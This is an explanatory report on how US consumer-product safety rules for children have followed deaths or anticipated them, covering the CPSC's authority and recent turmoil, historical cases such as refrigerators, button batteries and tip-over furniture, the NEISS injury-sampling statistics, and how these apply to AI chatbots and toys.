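# Incident-Driven and Anticipatory Safety Regulation for Consumer AI Products

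## The two approaches and the agency that handles product safety

Governments regulate the safety of consumer products in two broad ways. In incident-driven regulation, lawmakers or agencies make rules in response to recorded injuries or deaths. In anticipatory regulation, they require testing, assessment or restriction before anyone has recorded harm. Many American safety rules for children's products were incident-driven. Children died, officials counted the deaths, and a standard followed, sometimes years later. Children now also talk to chatbots and to AI toys, which are physical toys that use a generative AI model to hold open-ended conversations. This raises the question of whether lawmakers and companies will again address harms to children only after deaths.

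Few products fall wholly under one approach. Before a company can sell a new crib model in the United States, for example, it must have the crib tested by a laboratory approved by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for most household products. It must repeat the tests if it changes the design in any important way, and at set intervals while production continues. This part of the regime is anticipatory because the tests are required even if no child has been harmed in that model. But the laboratory measures the gaps between the slats because infants had slipped through wider gaps and strangled. And if a child dies in a crib that passed every test, the company must report the death and may end up recalling the product. Such rules protect new cribs against known hazards but do much less against unfamiliar ones, for which no test exists yet.

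### Four points at which the law can act

Regulators can set a standard, require a test or ban a product before it is sold. Once it is in use, the law can require the maker to monitor for safety problems and report them, and inspectors can check what shops and websites are selling. After an injury, officials can investigate, warn the public and press for a recall, and the injured person or the family can sue for damages. The current compilation of the main federal statute, U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), has separate sections on damages suits and on private remedies, so the agency's work does not replace lawsuits.

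A regulator acting before a product is sold has to predict whether it will cause harm, often from tests on a few samples. A judge hearing a damages claim has the facts of a particular injury, but only after someone has been hurt. The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a product safer before anyone is hurt, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to redesign it.

### How harm comes to notice

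Once a product is on sale, the speed of the response to a hazard depends on how officials learn about it. In passive surveillance, an agency waits for people or companies to send in reports. For example, a parent can use the federal website SaferProducts.gov to report that a night-light burned their child. This method is cheap, but it misses cases where the parent did not connect the injury to the product or did not know where to report it. In active surveillance, staff systematically search records or samples for cases. The CPSC does this with a sample of hospital emergency departments through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). This can find injuries that nobody reported to the agency, but only if hospital staff recorded which product was involved.

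A count of cases means little without exposure, which is the number of users or hours of use. Analysts divide the count by exposure to get a rate. Ten injuries amount to one per 2,000 owners if 20,000 people own the product, but one per two million if 20 million do. At the lower rate, the product may be safer than the one it replaced.

Detection lag is the time between the first harm from a product and the recognition of that harm by a body able to act. It is only part of the delay in regulation. In a letter to two senators, the National Consumers League (2026), an advocacy group, described the history of a proposed standard for recreational off-highway vehicles (small open buggies for rough ground). The CPSC published a notice about a standard in October 2009 and proposed one in November 2014, having identified 550 incidents between 2003 and 2013 in which 231 people died. It withdrew the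 proposal in August 2025. The CPSC had recognized the harm by 2009 but issued no rule in the almost sixteen years between the notice and the withdrawal.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

Congress created the CPSC in 1972 with the Consumer Product Safety Act. The agency also enforces narrower laws, including the Refrigerator Safety Act, the Poison Prevention Packaging Act and the Child Nicotine Poisoning Prevention Act, according to CPSC's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025). These laws seem to respond to products that had already hurt people. The agency oversees more than 15,000 types of product, according to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*. The 1972 act provides for five commissioners, no more than three from one party.

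The CPSC's task is to protect the public from "unreasonable risk of injury". Kitchen knives cut people every day but stay on sale, because a knife that could not cut would be useless and buyers can see the danger. A risk is unreasonable when it is serious or likely enough to justify the cost of reducing it. The CPSC must set out this weighing in formal findings before it can issue most standards, and the process is slow.

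The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write mandatory standards and ban products that no standard would make safe enough. It can seek or order a recall, after which selling the recalled goods is illegal. It can also pursue civil penalties against companies that break the rules or report a hazard late, and the most serious cases can become criminal. In practice, it does much of its work through negotiation. In fiscal year 2024, according to an earlier letter that the National Consumers League attached to its own, the CPSC negotiated and carried out 333 recalls covering 41 million products and helped establish 26 voluntary standards, which firms are not legally required to follow.

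The National Consumers League credits the CPSC with helping to bring about large declines, including 80 percent falls in crib deaths between 1973 and 2018 and in child poisonings between 1972 and 2020. The figures come from the CPSC's own anniversary statement, and they compare one year with another without separating the effect of rules from that of better medical care or changed habits at home. The agency surely deserves some credit, but it is hard to tell how much from these figures.

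### The agency since May 2025

The Commission that would have to deal with any new hazard to children has spent much of the past two years in dispute over who runs it. In May 2025 its three Democratic members, Mary T. Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr., voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, out of CPSC headquarters. The representatives had come to dismiss staff. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026) reports that Boyle and Trumka received termination emails later that day. Hoehn-Saric did not, but the administration still kept him from his duties. The statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House alleged neither.

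A federal judge in Maryland reinstated the three commissioners in June 2025, but the Supreme Court blocked that order in July by a vote of six to three. On June 29, 2026, the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* described the ruling as holding that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit applied that ruling to the CPSC on September 22, 2026 and upheld the removals. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reported that the Maryland judge closed the case on November 30. Because a president can now replace commissioners at will, the agency's priorities can change as quickly as the president's.

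The removals also left the agency short of a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act as a commission. One of the last two commissioners left in August 2025, after voting with the other, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, to give the chairman virtually all of the Commission's authority. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* notes that no court had ruled on whether this was lawful. The Commission lacked a quorum for about a year. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) reports that Karen Sessions took the oath in August 2026 and Brien Lorenze on September 8, restoring the quorum. Feldman's term ran out in October 2026, though the law lets him stay for up to a year without a new nomination.

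The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed abolishing the CPSC as a separate body and moving its functions to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under a new assistant secretary. The move would need an act of Congress, and the CPSC said it would continue to operate independently until one passed, according to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*. The 2027 request, dated April 3, 2026, repeats the proposal.

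The agency's budget request is for $135 million and 459 full-time staff. Critics call this a cut of 10 percent in money and 14 percent in staff, which is correct relative to fiscal 2025, when the agency had about $151 million and 534 positions. But Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) notes that the plan foresees no reduction from the 459 staff in the previous year's request. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) puts staff at 569 in fiscal 2023, so the agency would have lost nearly a fifth of its staff in four years.

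The dispute over the transfer is mostly about authority. In a joint letter of May 2026, the National Consumers League and its allies argued that HHS has no statutory power to set product standards or oversee recalls, and that product safety would have to compete for attention with Medicare and drug regulation. If Congress gave HHS those powers, that would answer most of the first objection but not the second.

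### Two accounts of its performance

The agency describes this period as a success. In September 2026, Feldman spoke of "unprecedented enforcement results" and of records set. CPSC's *Independent Inspector General Credits CPSC Leadership with Reversing Longstanding Management Failures* (2026), released in October, quotes the inspector general as saying that senior leaders had taken steps to improve the "tone at the top". The release also lists 11 new internal directives, a new analytic center for identifying unsafe products and illegal shipments, and progress in modernizing the injury surveillance systems.

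The inspector general's praise is for the agency's management. A year earlier, the same inspector general praised the leadership just as highly in the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but also reported that a hiring freeze and budget pressure had set the work back. The agency had lost its only internal control auditor and could not fill the post. Some problems predate the current leadership, including the CPSC's failure to properly complete its required annual reports to Congress for 2020, 2021 and 2022. These findings don't show whether fewer people are getting hurt.

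Critics, including Consumer Reports in *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026), think the CPSC is in decline, and former staff fear that it is weaker than it has ever been. Their strongest evidence is probably the four proposed rules that the agency withdrew on August 20, 2025. Two covered off-highway vehicles. A third would have required protection against blade injuries on table saws, which the CPSC had estimated would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year. The fourth would have banned aerosol dusters containing more than a set amount of certain propellants, which people inhale to get high. The CPSC knew of more than 1,000 deaths from this between 2012 and 2021.

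The agency said the proposals no longer matched its priorities and failed to advance safety. Feldman's *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*, delivered a week later, promised to concentrate on hazards where the evidence shows that federal intervention can save lives. That principle is reasonable, and the 2014 vehicle proposal did rest on old data. But the principle is a poor fit for the dusters, where the proposal was a year old and the deaths numbered at least 1,000. In the formal withdrawal notice, the Commission did not address the earlier estimates and stated only that it no longer intended to issue final rules.

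### Articles and software

Even a fully staffed CPSC would find a chatbot awkward to regulate. The agency's statute defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers, which fits a toaster better than a chatbot. The lawyers Berbari and Laws point to a parallel problem in the courts, where a defective toaster plainly counts as a product but an intangible AI system may not. Judges long hesitated to treat software as a product in liability cases. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a federal decision in Florida, about the chatbot app Character.AI, as a sign that this is changing. But a liability ruling does not expand what the CPSC may regulate, because that depends on the agency's own statute.

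The act's procedures also assume that a product is a physical object. A children's product certificate names the place and date of manufacture and the laboratory that did the testing. A recall removes a product from the home or gets it repaired. A company can change its chatbot's behavior overnight for every user, so a fix can be much faster than any recall, but last month's test may describe a system that no longer exists. The act also defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A child's growing dependence on an artificial friend does not fit easily into any of these categories until it leads to harm that a doctor or coroner would record.

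The CPSC made AI a priority in its plan for fiscal 2021. Its staff proposed a framework for evaluating AI products in CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, which carries a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it. Crowell & Moring's *Playtime With AI?* (2026) reported that three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, wrote to the CPSC in January 2026 with concerns about AI in children's toys. Toys are an easier case for the agency than chatbot apps because they are physical articles. The CPSC can certainly act if a talking bear's battery overheats or an eye comes loose. Its authority over what the bear says to a four-year-old is less clear, and it is doubtful that the agency has any authority over a chatbot that exists only as a phone app.

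## How children's deaths have led to product rules

Several of the laws that the CPSC enforces are older than the agency. Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act in 1956 and the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, both after children had been dying for years from common household products. More recent laws on button batteries and on dressers that tip over also followed years of children's deaths.

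The process usually starts with a product that sells well and does its job. A few children die in different towns, months apart, and each death looks like one family's accident. A coroner in Ohio has no reason to know about a similar case in Texas. Eventually a doctor, a poison center or a reporter notices a pattern. A campaign follows, often led in recent decades by bereaved parents. Legislators pass a law, an agency turns it into a technical standard, and manufacturers change what they make. Children can go on dying for years afterward because the old products are still in people's homes.

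### Refrigerators that opened only from the outside

Refrigerators of the early 1950s had latches that opened only from the outside. A child who climbed into a discarded one could not get out, and the insulated walls kept out air and muffled any screams. In 1951 California made it illegal to discard a refrigerator where children could reach it, and in 1953 it required owners to remove the door or latch first. *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children*, a 1985 study by the epidemiologist Kraus of Californian death certificates from 1960 to 1981, gives these dates. The state's legislators presumably knew of deaths by 1951.

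Those laws relied on owners to act. Congress considered regulating the refrigerator's design instead. In April 1954, a subcommittee held a hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Safety devices on household refrigerators* (1954), on two bills to require inside latches. In June 1956, Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama entered into the Congressional Record a count of 54 children who had become trapped in household refrigerators, 39 of whom died.

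The National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior* acknowledged in October 1956 that other accidents killed many more children, but said the "appalling spectacle" of children suffocating in refrigerators had aroused wide interest. To find out how hard a trapped child can push, the Bureau, a federal laboratory, ran a test with the federal Children's Bureau in late 1955. They had about 60 children aged two to five push against the door of a box decorated as a red Santa Claus chimney. Many could not push with more than 10 pounds of force, and a latch that released at so little force was difficult to manufacture.

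A House subcommittee then asked for more realistic tests. The researchers built a playhouse with the inside dimensions of a refrigerator, lured children in with a Disney cartoon and shut the door, leaving them in the dark. Observers watched through a night-viewing device and let children out after three minutes at most, or sooner if they became too upset. The team tested 201 children, and the manufacturers' trade association paid most of the cost. Whether a child got out depended heavily on age, height and weight, and on the ability to push purposefully in the right place.

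President Eisenhower signed the act on August 2, 1956, nine days after formal testing began. The act, as published by the CPSC, gave the Secretary of Commerce a year to issue a standard for release devices, and new refrigerators had to comply from October 30, 1958. The standard set the opening force at 15 pounds. Kraus points out that a significant proportion of the children tested could not push that hard. Manufacturers largely switched to magnetic seals, which need no latch.

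The old refrigerators lasted about 15 years, and many then sat in yards and basements. The CPSC recorded 96 entrapment deaths between 1973 and the mid-1980s. Chest freezers were a problem for even longer, and the CPSC counted 27 children who suffocated in old ones between 1980 and 1999. Kraus also identified 31 children in California who had suffocated in dryers, washers, coolers and similar containers, which the refrigerator standard did not cover.

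### Medicines and household chemicals

Poisoning killed far more children than refrigerators did. CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Launch* (2006) quotes Hal Stratton, then the agency's chairman, as saying that yearly deaths in the 1960s were 15 times the current number of about 30, which implies roughly 450 a year. Congress created National Poison Prevention Week in 1961 to encourage parents to keep dangerous substances out of reach, but it did not pass a law about the packaging until 1970.

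The 1970 act lets the government require packages that young children find hard to open but most adults can manage. As with the refrigerators, the tests involve children. A package passes only if at least 80 percent of a panel of children aged about three and a half to four still cannot open it after an adult has shown them how. The first rule, in 1972, covered aspirin because it was the substance most often involved in poisonings of young children, according to CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons*. The rules now cover about 30 categories of medicines and household products.

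### Button batteries

A button battery stuck in a child's throat drives a current through the surrounding tissue, producing a caustic alkali. The alkali can burn through the esophagus in as little as two hours, according to CPSC's *Making Families Safer from Button Cell or Coin Battery Dangers*. American doctors published a fatal case in 1977. Small flat batteries later spread to remote controls, greeting cards and light-up shoes, and by September 2023 more than 70 children had died, according to a CPSC statement (2023).

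The agency's publications are inconsistent about when many of these deaths happened. *Making Families Safer* lists 27 deaths and about 54,300 emergency room visits from 2011 through 2021. The September statement reports at least 27 deaths between 2016 and 2021, which would be nearly twice as many per year.

Reese Hamsmith died in December 2020, at 18 months old, after swallowing a coin battery. Her mother, Trista Hamsmith, campaigned for a law, and Congress passed Reese's Law in August 2022, 45 years after the published case. The law required the CPSC to write a standard protecting children aged six and under. The agency proposed the standard in February 2023 (*Safety Standard and Notification Requirements for Button Cell or Coin Batteries*) and issued the final version that September (*Safety Standard for Button Cell or Coin Batteries*).

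The agency could move quickly partly because it adopted an outside body's existing standard, which requires battery compartments that children cannot easily open. The Toy Association's *CPSC Establishes New Federal Mandatory Safety Standard for Button Cell Batteries* notes that the trade group supported the law. Toys were exempt because they already had their own standard. Before 2022, federal law required secure battery compartments in toys but not in television remotes, though a toddler could find the same battery in either.

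### Dressers and other furniture

A dresser tips over when the weight on its open drawers moves the center of gravity in front of its feet, and a small child can easily cause this by pulling out the drawers and climbing them like stairs. Furniture was killing children long before anyone campaigned about it. Among the Californian deaths that Kraus classified, 113 children died with the head or neck pinned between objects outside a crib, typically because furniture had fallen on them. Refrigerators and freezers killed 84 children in the same records, and by then refrigerators had a federal standard but furniture did not.

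By the CPSC's count, tipping dressers and similar furniture killed about 200 children between 2000 and early 2022. IKEA recalled about 29 million chests and dressers in 2016 after several deaths, and bereaved families formed Parents Against Tip-Overs in 2018. The CPSC began work on its own rule in 2017 and finished it in the autumn of 2022. That December, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which gave the agency a faster way to adopt an industry standard if it was strict enough. The act requires tests to simulate a child weighing up to 60 pounds and account for carpet, loaded drawers and several drawers open at once, whereas the older voluntary test used an empty dresser. In 2023, the CPSC adopted a standard that met the act's requirements.

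### The delays compared

| Hazard | First known deaths | Law or rule | Years between | Recorded deaths in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator entrapment | By 1951 | 1956, in force 1958 | 5 | At least 39 |
| Medicines and chemicals | By 1961 | 1970, first caps 1972 | 9 | Roughly 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Button batteries | 1977 | 2022, standard 2023 | 45 | More than 70 |
| Furniture tip-overs | 1960s | 2022, standard 2023 | About 60 | About 200 since 2000 alone |
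| Cribs | By 1968 | 1973 | 5 | No national total; 126 in California, 1960–81 |
| Inclined sleepers | After a 2009 launch | 2022 | Up to 13 | About 100, linked to one model |

The dates in the second column are approximate. They mark the earliest sign that somebody had recorded such deaths, and in most rows the first death was probably earlier. The poisoning total is an estimate. Over nine years, the 1972 level of 216 deaths a year would come to about 1,900, and the level Stratton described would come to about 4,000. The crib figure includes some deaths that occurred after the rule.

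The number of deaths does not predict how long Congress takes to act. Furniture killed more children in California than refrigerators did, yet the federal law on furniture came 66 years after the one on refrigerators. Poisonings were far more common than either, but Congress took longer to act on them than on refrigerators, although the dates for refrigerators are uncertain.

Legislators can also act within months. In the spring of 1959, reports came in from across the country of infants suffocating under plastic dry-cleaning bags that parents had reused as mattress and pillow covers. More than 50 children had died by June, according to the historian Jeffrey Meikle, as retold in the magazine Distillations. California's law took effect on July 6, but it required only a printed warning on thin bags large enough to fit over a child's head. Kraus counted 109 deaths from such bags in California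 between 1960 and 1981, though the rate fell significantly in the 1970s, more than a decade after the law. Kraus suggested punching small holes in the plastic, which would have protected babies even if their parents hadn't read the warning.

### Why deaths move legislatures when warnings do not

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that new laws become likely when officials recognize a problem while a workable proposal is available and the political mood favors it. A disaster can make officials recognize the problem, but Kingdon thought this was rarely enough on its own, and that a disaster had more effect when it confirmed a worry people already had.

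Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. Such events led to more policy change where organized experts and advocates were ready to use them, while attention tended to fade where there was no such group.

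Most product deaths don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because they are spread over years and thousands of miles, and officials may learn of them long after the families do. Refrigerator entrapments came closer because children often climbed in together. In 22 of the 59 fatal entrapments that Kraus found in California, two or three children died. That may help explain why a fairly small number of deaths got so much attention in the 1950s.

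For the other hazards, a campaign seems to have some of the same effect as a sudden disaster. A parent's testimony tells legislators about a particular child's death, and a bill named after the child reminds them of it through months of committee work. Campaigners also need a specific remedy to propose. Two Senate bills already included the inside latch by 1954, and Reese's Law could point the CPSC to a battery standard that engineers had largely written.

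Swimming pool drains show how little a warning can achieve. In 1982 the CPSC reported that suction from wading pool drains had disemboweled five children, and it urged pools to install covers. Between 1985 and 2002 the United States recorded 147 drain injuries, 36 of them fatal. In June 2002 a spa drain held seven-year-old Virginia Graeme Baker underwater until she drowned. Her mother campaigned for a law. The family had connections that few bereaved families have, as Virginia's grandfather was James Baker, a former secretary of state. Congress passed an act in her name in December 2007, more than five years after her death and twenty-five years after the CPSC's warning.

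When legislators act on a warning, they impose a definite cost on manufacturers to prevent a harm that may never happen, and nobody can identify the child the rule would save. Manufacturers know which factory would have to retool, so they have reason to lobby against the rule. After a death, the victim is known, and an opponent of the rule may have to argue against it in front of the child's parents.

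### Whether rules come only after deaths

These cases cannot show that rules always follow deaths, because anyone collecting them starts from rules and works back. If a designer spots a gap that could trap a child's head and closes it before production, nobody dies, no law follows, and the case never enters the history. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes former CPSC commissioner Robert Adler on the "Great Safety Paradox", his term for the idea that the better regulators protect people, the less anyone notices. For example, few parents know why crib slats are so close together.

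The sample also leaves out hazards that have killed children without leading to a rule. A history written in 2021, for example, would have left out button batteries in household products because no law covered them yet. Such omissions make the typical delay look shorter than it is. The sample also omits hazards that designers prevented, which makes deaths look more necessary than they are. A fair test would follow a set of warnings made before anyone knew the outcomes, including false alarms, where a rule would have cost money and saved nobody.

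Even rules based on measurements of the human body can be incident-driven. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured infants in 1972 to help work out how close together crib slats should be, and the Bureau of Standards measured how hard children push. In both cases, officials had taken up the problem because children had died, and they used the measurements to help choose the limit.

The limits on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, are a better counterexample. Congress set them in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 (CPSIA), which also limited lead and made many children's product standards mandatory. The case against phthalates came mainly from effects on the reproductive systems of laboratory animals, and Congress did not wait for a child to die from exposure to them. Even so, the limits passed as part of a bill that a scandal about lead had made popular.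 In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*, Adler says that Congress drafted the act in response to headlines about toys containing lead. At least one child had died of lead poisoning, in 2006, after swallowing a metal charm.

Adler also describes a study of organohalogens, a large family of chemicals that includes many flame retardants. The CPSC was working with the National Academy of Sciences to assess them as a family, since the agency might never keep up with manufacturers if it assessed hundreds of chemicals one at a time. The work was still research when Adler described it, so it is weaker evidence than the phthalate limits.

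The packaging rules are partly anticipatory too. Because they cover most prescription medicines taken by mouth, a new drug normally has to come in a child-resistant container even if no child has ever swallowed it. Congress extended this requirement to liquid nicotine with the Child Nicotine Poisoning Prevention Act of 2015, when electronic cigarettes had been widely sold for less than a decade.

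Judging by these cases, Congress seems to need deaths or a scandal before it creates a new kind of rule for children's products, but it will extend an existing rule to a new product on much less evidence. The claim that rules come only after deaths is therefore not literally true.

### How far deaths and injuries fell

Adler, who served at the CPSC from 2009 to 2021, lists large improvements over the agency's first half-century. Like the agency, he cites declines in crib deaths and poisonings. According to his figures, as quoted by Conversable Economist, injuries fell by 88 percent for baby walkers and 55 percent for in-ground swimming pools, residential fires fell by 43 percent, and the rate of bicycle injuries fell by 35 percent. Deaths in refrigerators and under garage doors have almost disappeared. Any of these figures that are raw counts understate the fall in risk, because the population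 grew over the same period.

Other changes could explain part of this. Fewer people smoke in bed than in the 1970s, and more homes have smoke alarms, so fires would probably have declined anyway. Children may also ride bicycles less. The blog adds that lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations might have made products safer without an agency, and that Adler may tend to overstate the benefits of regulation.

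The best data are on poisoning. *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020), a CPSC staff report, lists 216 deaths of children under five in 1972, 149 in 1973 (a 31 percent drop) and 17 in 2018. But if Stratton's comparison is right and uses similar definitions, deaths had already roughly halved between the 1960s and 1972, before most of the new caps reached homes. Qin also warns that changes in how officials code causes of death make the figures before and after 1999 hard to compare, and that packaging could not have prevented every death in the count.

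CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant caps saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and oral prescription medicines. The analysis allowed for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of the medicines people used. For aspirin, it also allowed for a decline in fatal overdoses among children given the drug as treatment. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, later estimated that the packaging had cut the aspirin death rate among young children by about a third, which is a large effect but much smaller than the total decline.

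The economist W. Kip Viscusi disputed even this kind of benefit. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* reports no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and a rise in poisonings from related products without them. Viscusi attributes this to a "lulling effect", in which parents trust the cap and become careless, or leave it off because it is a nuisance. These results may be compatible with the CPSC's, because Viscusi studied poisonings and the agency studied deaths. A cap that slows a child down could reduce the number of tablets swallowed, which would prevent some deaths without preventing the poisonings.

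Ninety-eight young children died of unintentional poisoning in 2022, the most since 1976, according to Safety+Health's *Poisoning deaths among young kids highest in nearly 50 years*. That is 55 percent below the 1972 figure, a smaller decline than the 80 percent Adler cites. Narcotics and hallucinogens accounted for 59 of the deaths. This category can include illegal drugs, which don't come in child-resistant packages. But the other 39 deaths are more than twice the 2018 total for all substances, so these drugs do not seem to explain all of the increase.

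The first crib standard shows the risk of crediting a rule too soon with preventing deaths and injuries. The CPSC claimed that the standard had reduced injuries and deaths by 40 percent, but Kraus found no significant fall in crib strangulations in California through 1981. Families kept using old cribs, and some new ones had hazards that the standard did not cover. The large decline that Adler reports may have come later, as the old cribs wore out.

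The evidence for the refrigerator standard is stronger, because old and new models were in use at the same time. Kraus could not rule out better supervision or stricter enforcement of the state's disposal law as causes of the overall decline in deaths. But none of the fatal entrapments in California from 1972 through 1981 involved a refrigerator made after the federal standard took effect, even though an informal survey of one Los Angeles County dump in 1983 found several newer ones.

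## How hospitals supply injury data

Kraus used death certificates from a single state to evaluate the refrigerator standard. The CPSC needs national figures on injuries as well as deaths. It gets most of its injury figures from the hospital emergency departments in NEISS and estimates the national number of injuries from the cases they record.

### One injury, from the emergency room to the database

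Suppose a four-year-old cuts a finger on a broken toy truck, and a parent takes the child to a hospital in the sample. A nurse or doctor asks how it happened and writes the answer in the medical record. According to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, a coordinator at the hospital reads all the emergency records at the end of the day and picks out the ones that qualify. A visit qualifies if it involved a consumer product or the poisoning of a child under five, according to CPSC's *NEISS Overview Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

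The coordinator, or a contractor working for the CPSC, then turns the record into 16 fields. CPSC's *Coding section*, a lesson for new coders, lists the fields, which include the patient's age, the diagnosis, the injured body part, the place, the intent and up to two products. Each type of product has its own code. The last field is a short comment, where the coder might write that the patient cut a finger on a broken toy truck at home.

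Reviewing a record takes about 30 seconds and coding one takes two minutes, according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office. In 2023, half of the records reached the agency within seven days of treatment, and 90 percent within 52 days. The operation costs about $9.4 million a year, most of which goes to the hospitals and coding contractors.

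The injury data depend on what the nurse wrote in the chart. Coders work from the chart and never interview the patient, so if it mentions only a cut finger, the coder cannot record that a toy was involved. Charts are often incomplete, and even the patient's race was unknown in a quarter of the 2023 records.

A chart can also mention a product that had nothing wrong with it. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were involved in about 3.1 million estimated injuries in 2024, and many of these patients presumably just tripped. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*, which reports the figure, cautions that the product involved may not be the cause.

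### From a hundred hospitals to a national estimate

The CPSC drew its current sample in 2021 from a list of 4,723 hospitals, whose emergency departments handled about 156 million visits a year. In the statistical part of its filing, the CPSC divides the hospitals into five groups (strata), four based on the number of emergency visits and one for children's hospitals.

| Stratum | Emergency visits a year | Hospitals on the list | Hospitals in the sample | Basic weight |
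|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 33,280 | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 |
| Medium | 33,281–56,995 | 860 | 26 | 33.1 |
| Large | 56,996–92,195 | 528 | 12 | 44.0 |
| Very large | 92,196 or more | 286 | 11 | 26.0 |
| Children's | Any number | 65 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Total | | 4,723 | 100 | |

The basic weight is the number of hospitals in the stratum divided by the number in the sample. One case at a small hospital therefore stands for about 69 cases nationwide, and one at a children's hospital for about eight. The CPSC makes two adjustments to this:

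weight = (N ÷ n) × (n′ ÷ r) × R

Here N is the number of hospitals in the stratum and n is the number that the CPSC selected. Of those, n′ are still eligible and r reported that month, so the second term adjusts for eligible hospitals that did not report. R corrects for changes in the total number of emergency visits since the CPSC drew the sample. The national estimate for a product is the sum of the weights of all the cases that involve it.

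The second term matters a good deal because only 77 of the 100 places in the sample had a participating hospital in January 2025. When a hospital leaves, the CPSC tries to recruit the nearest one in the same stratum, then the next nearest, until one agrees.

Suppose coders record 30 injuries from the toy truck in a year: four at small hospitals, six at medium ones, five at large ones, three at very large ones and 12 at children's hospitals. Without the two adjustments, the national estimate is 4 × 69.4 + 6 × 33.1 + 5 × 44 + 3 × 26 + 12 × 8.1, or about 870 injuries.

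The public would not see that number, because the CPSC's website gives no figure for an estimate the agency considers unstable. An estimate is unstable if it is below 1,200, is based on fewer than 20 cases, or has a coefficient of variation above 33 percent. The coefficient of variation is the standard error, a measure of chance error from sampling, divided by the estimate. The truck has enough cases, but its estimate is below 1,200, largely because so many of the children went to children's hospitals, where each case has a low weight. CPSC staff could still read the 30 records.

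The system works much better for toys as a whole. In 2023 the sample contained 6,099 toy injuries, which gave a national estimate of 184,621 with a coefficient of variation of 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) ran from about 142,000 to 227,000. The estimate is precise enough to show that toy injuries far exceed the website's threshold, but a 10 percent rise from one year to the next could easily be due to chance.

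### How easily the sample misses a rare hazard

Because NEISS covers so few hospitals, a new hazard can hurt many people before any case appears in the sample. The CPSC expected its coders to review about 4.5 million emergency records in 2025, or about 2.9 percent of the 156 million visits. If each injured person independently has a 2.9 percent chance of going to a sampled hospital, the chance that the sample contains none of k injuries is (1 − 0.029)ᵏ.

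| Injuries treated nationwide in a year | Expected cases in the sample | Chance of no case at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 200 | 5.8 | 0.3% |

A product that sends ten children a year to hospital would be missing from the data in three years out of four. Infant deaths linked to the inclined sleeper, about 100 in total, occurred at roughly that rate. A product would have to cause about 690 injuries a year to reach the agency's threshold of 20 cases on average, and about 1,200 to reach its other threshold.

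These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the total of 4.5 million records is based on all 100 places in the sample being full. With 77 hospitals of the same average size, the chance of missing every one of 100 injuries would be about one in ten instead of one in twenty. The type of hospital makes a bigger difference. The sample includes about 12 percent of children's hospitals but only 1.4 percent of small ones. The chance of missing all of ten injured children would be about 24 percent if each went to a different children's hospital, and 86 percent if each went to a different small hospital.

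Finding one case is also not enough, because someone still has to recognize the hazard among the roughly 450,000 product injuries reported each year.

### Death certificates, coroners and interviews

The CPSC also collects cases from sources other than hospitals. Death certificates, coroners' and medical examiners' reports, news stories and consumer complaints supply more than 525,000 cases a year, more than hospitals supply. Separate rules require companies to report certain hazards. According to CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table*, the agency's files on deaths, incidents and investigations use the same product codes as NEISS, so an analyst can look up a product, such as bunk beds, in all of them.

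Death certificates can include children who died at home and never reached an emergency room, but a certificate may list the cause as suffocation without mentioning the crib. A coroner's report is often more useful, because an investigator may have visited the house and described how the child became trapped. None of these sources is a random sample, so the CPSC cannot weight the cases to estimate a national total, and a count of deaths from them is only a minimum.

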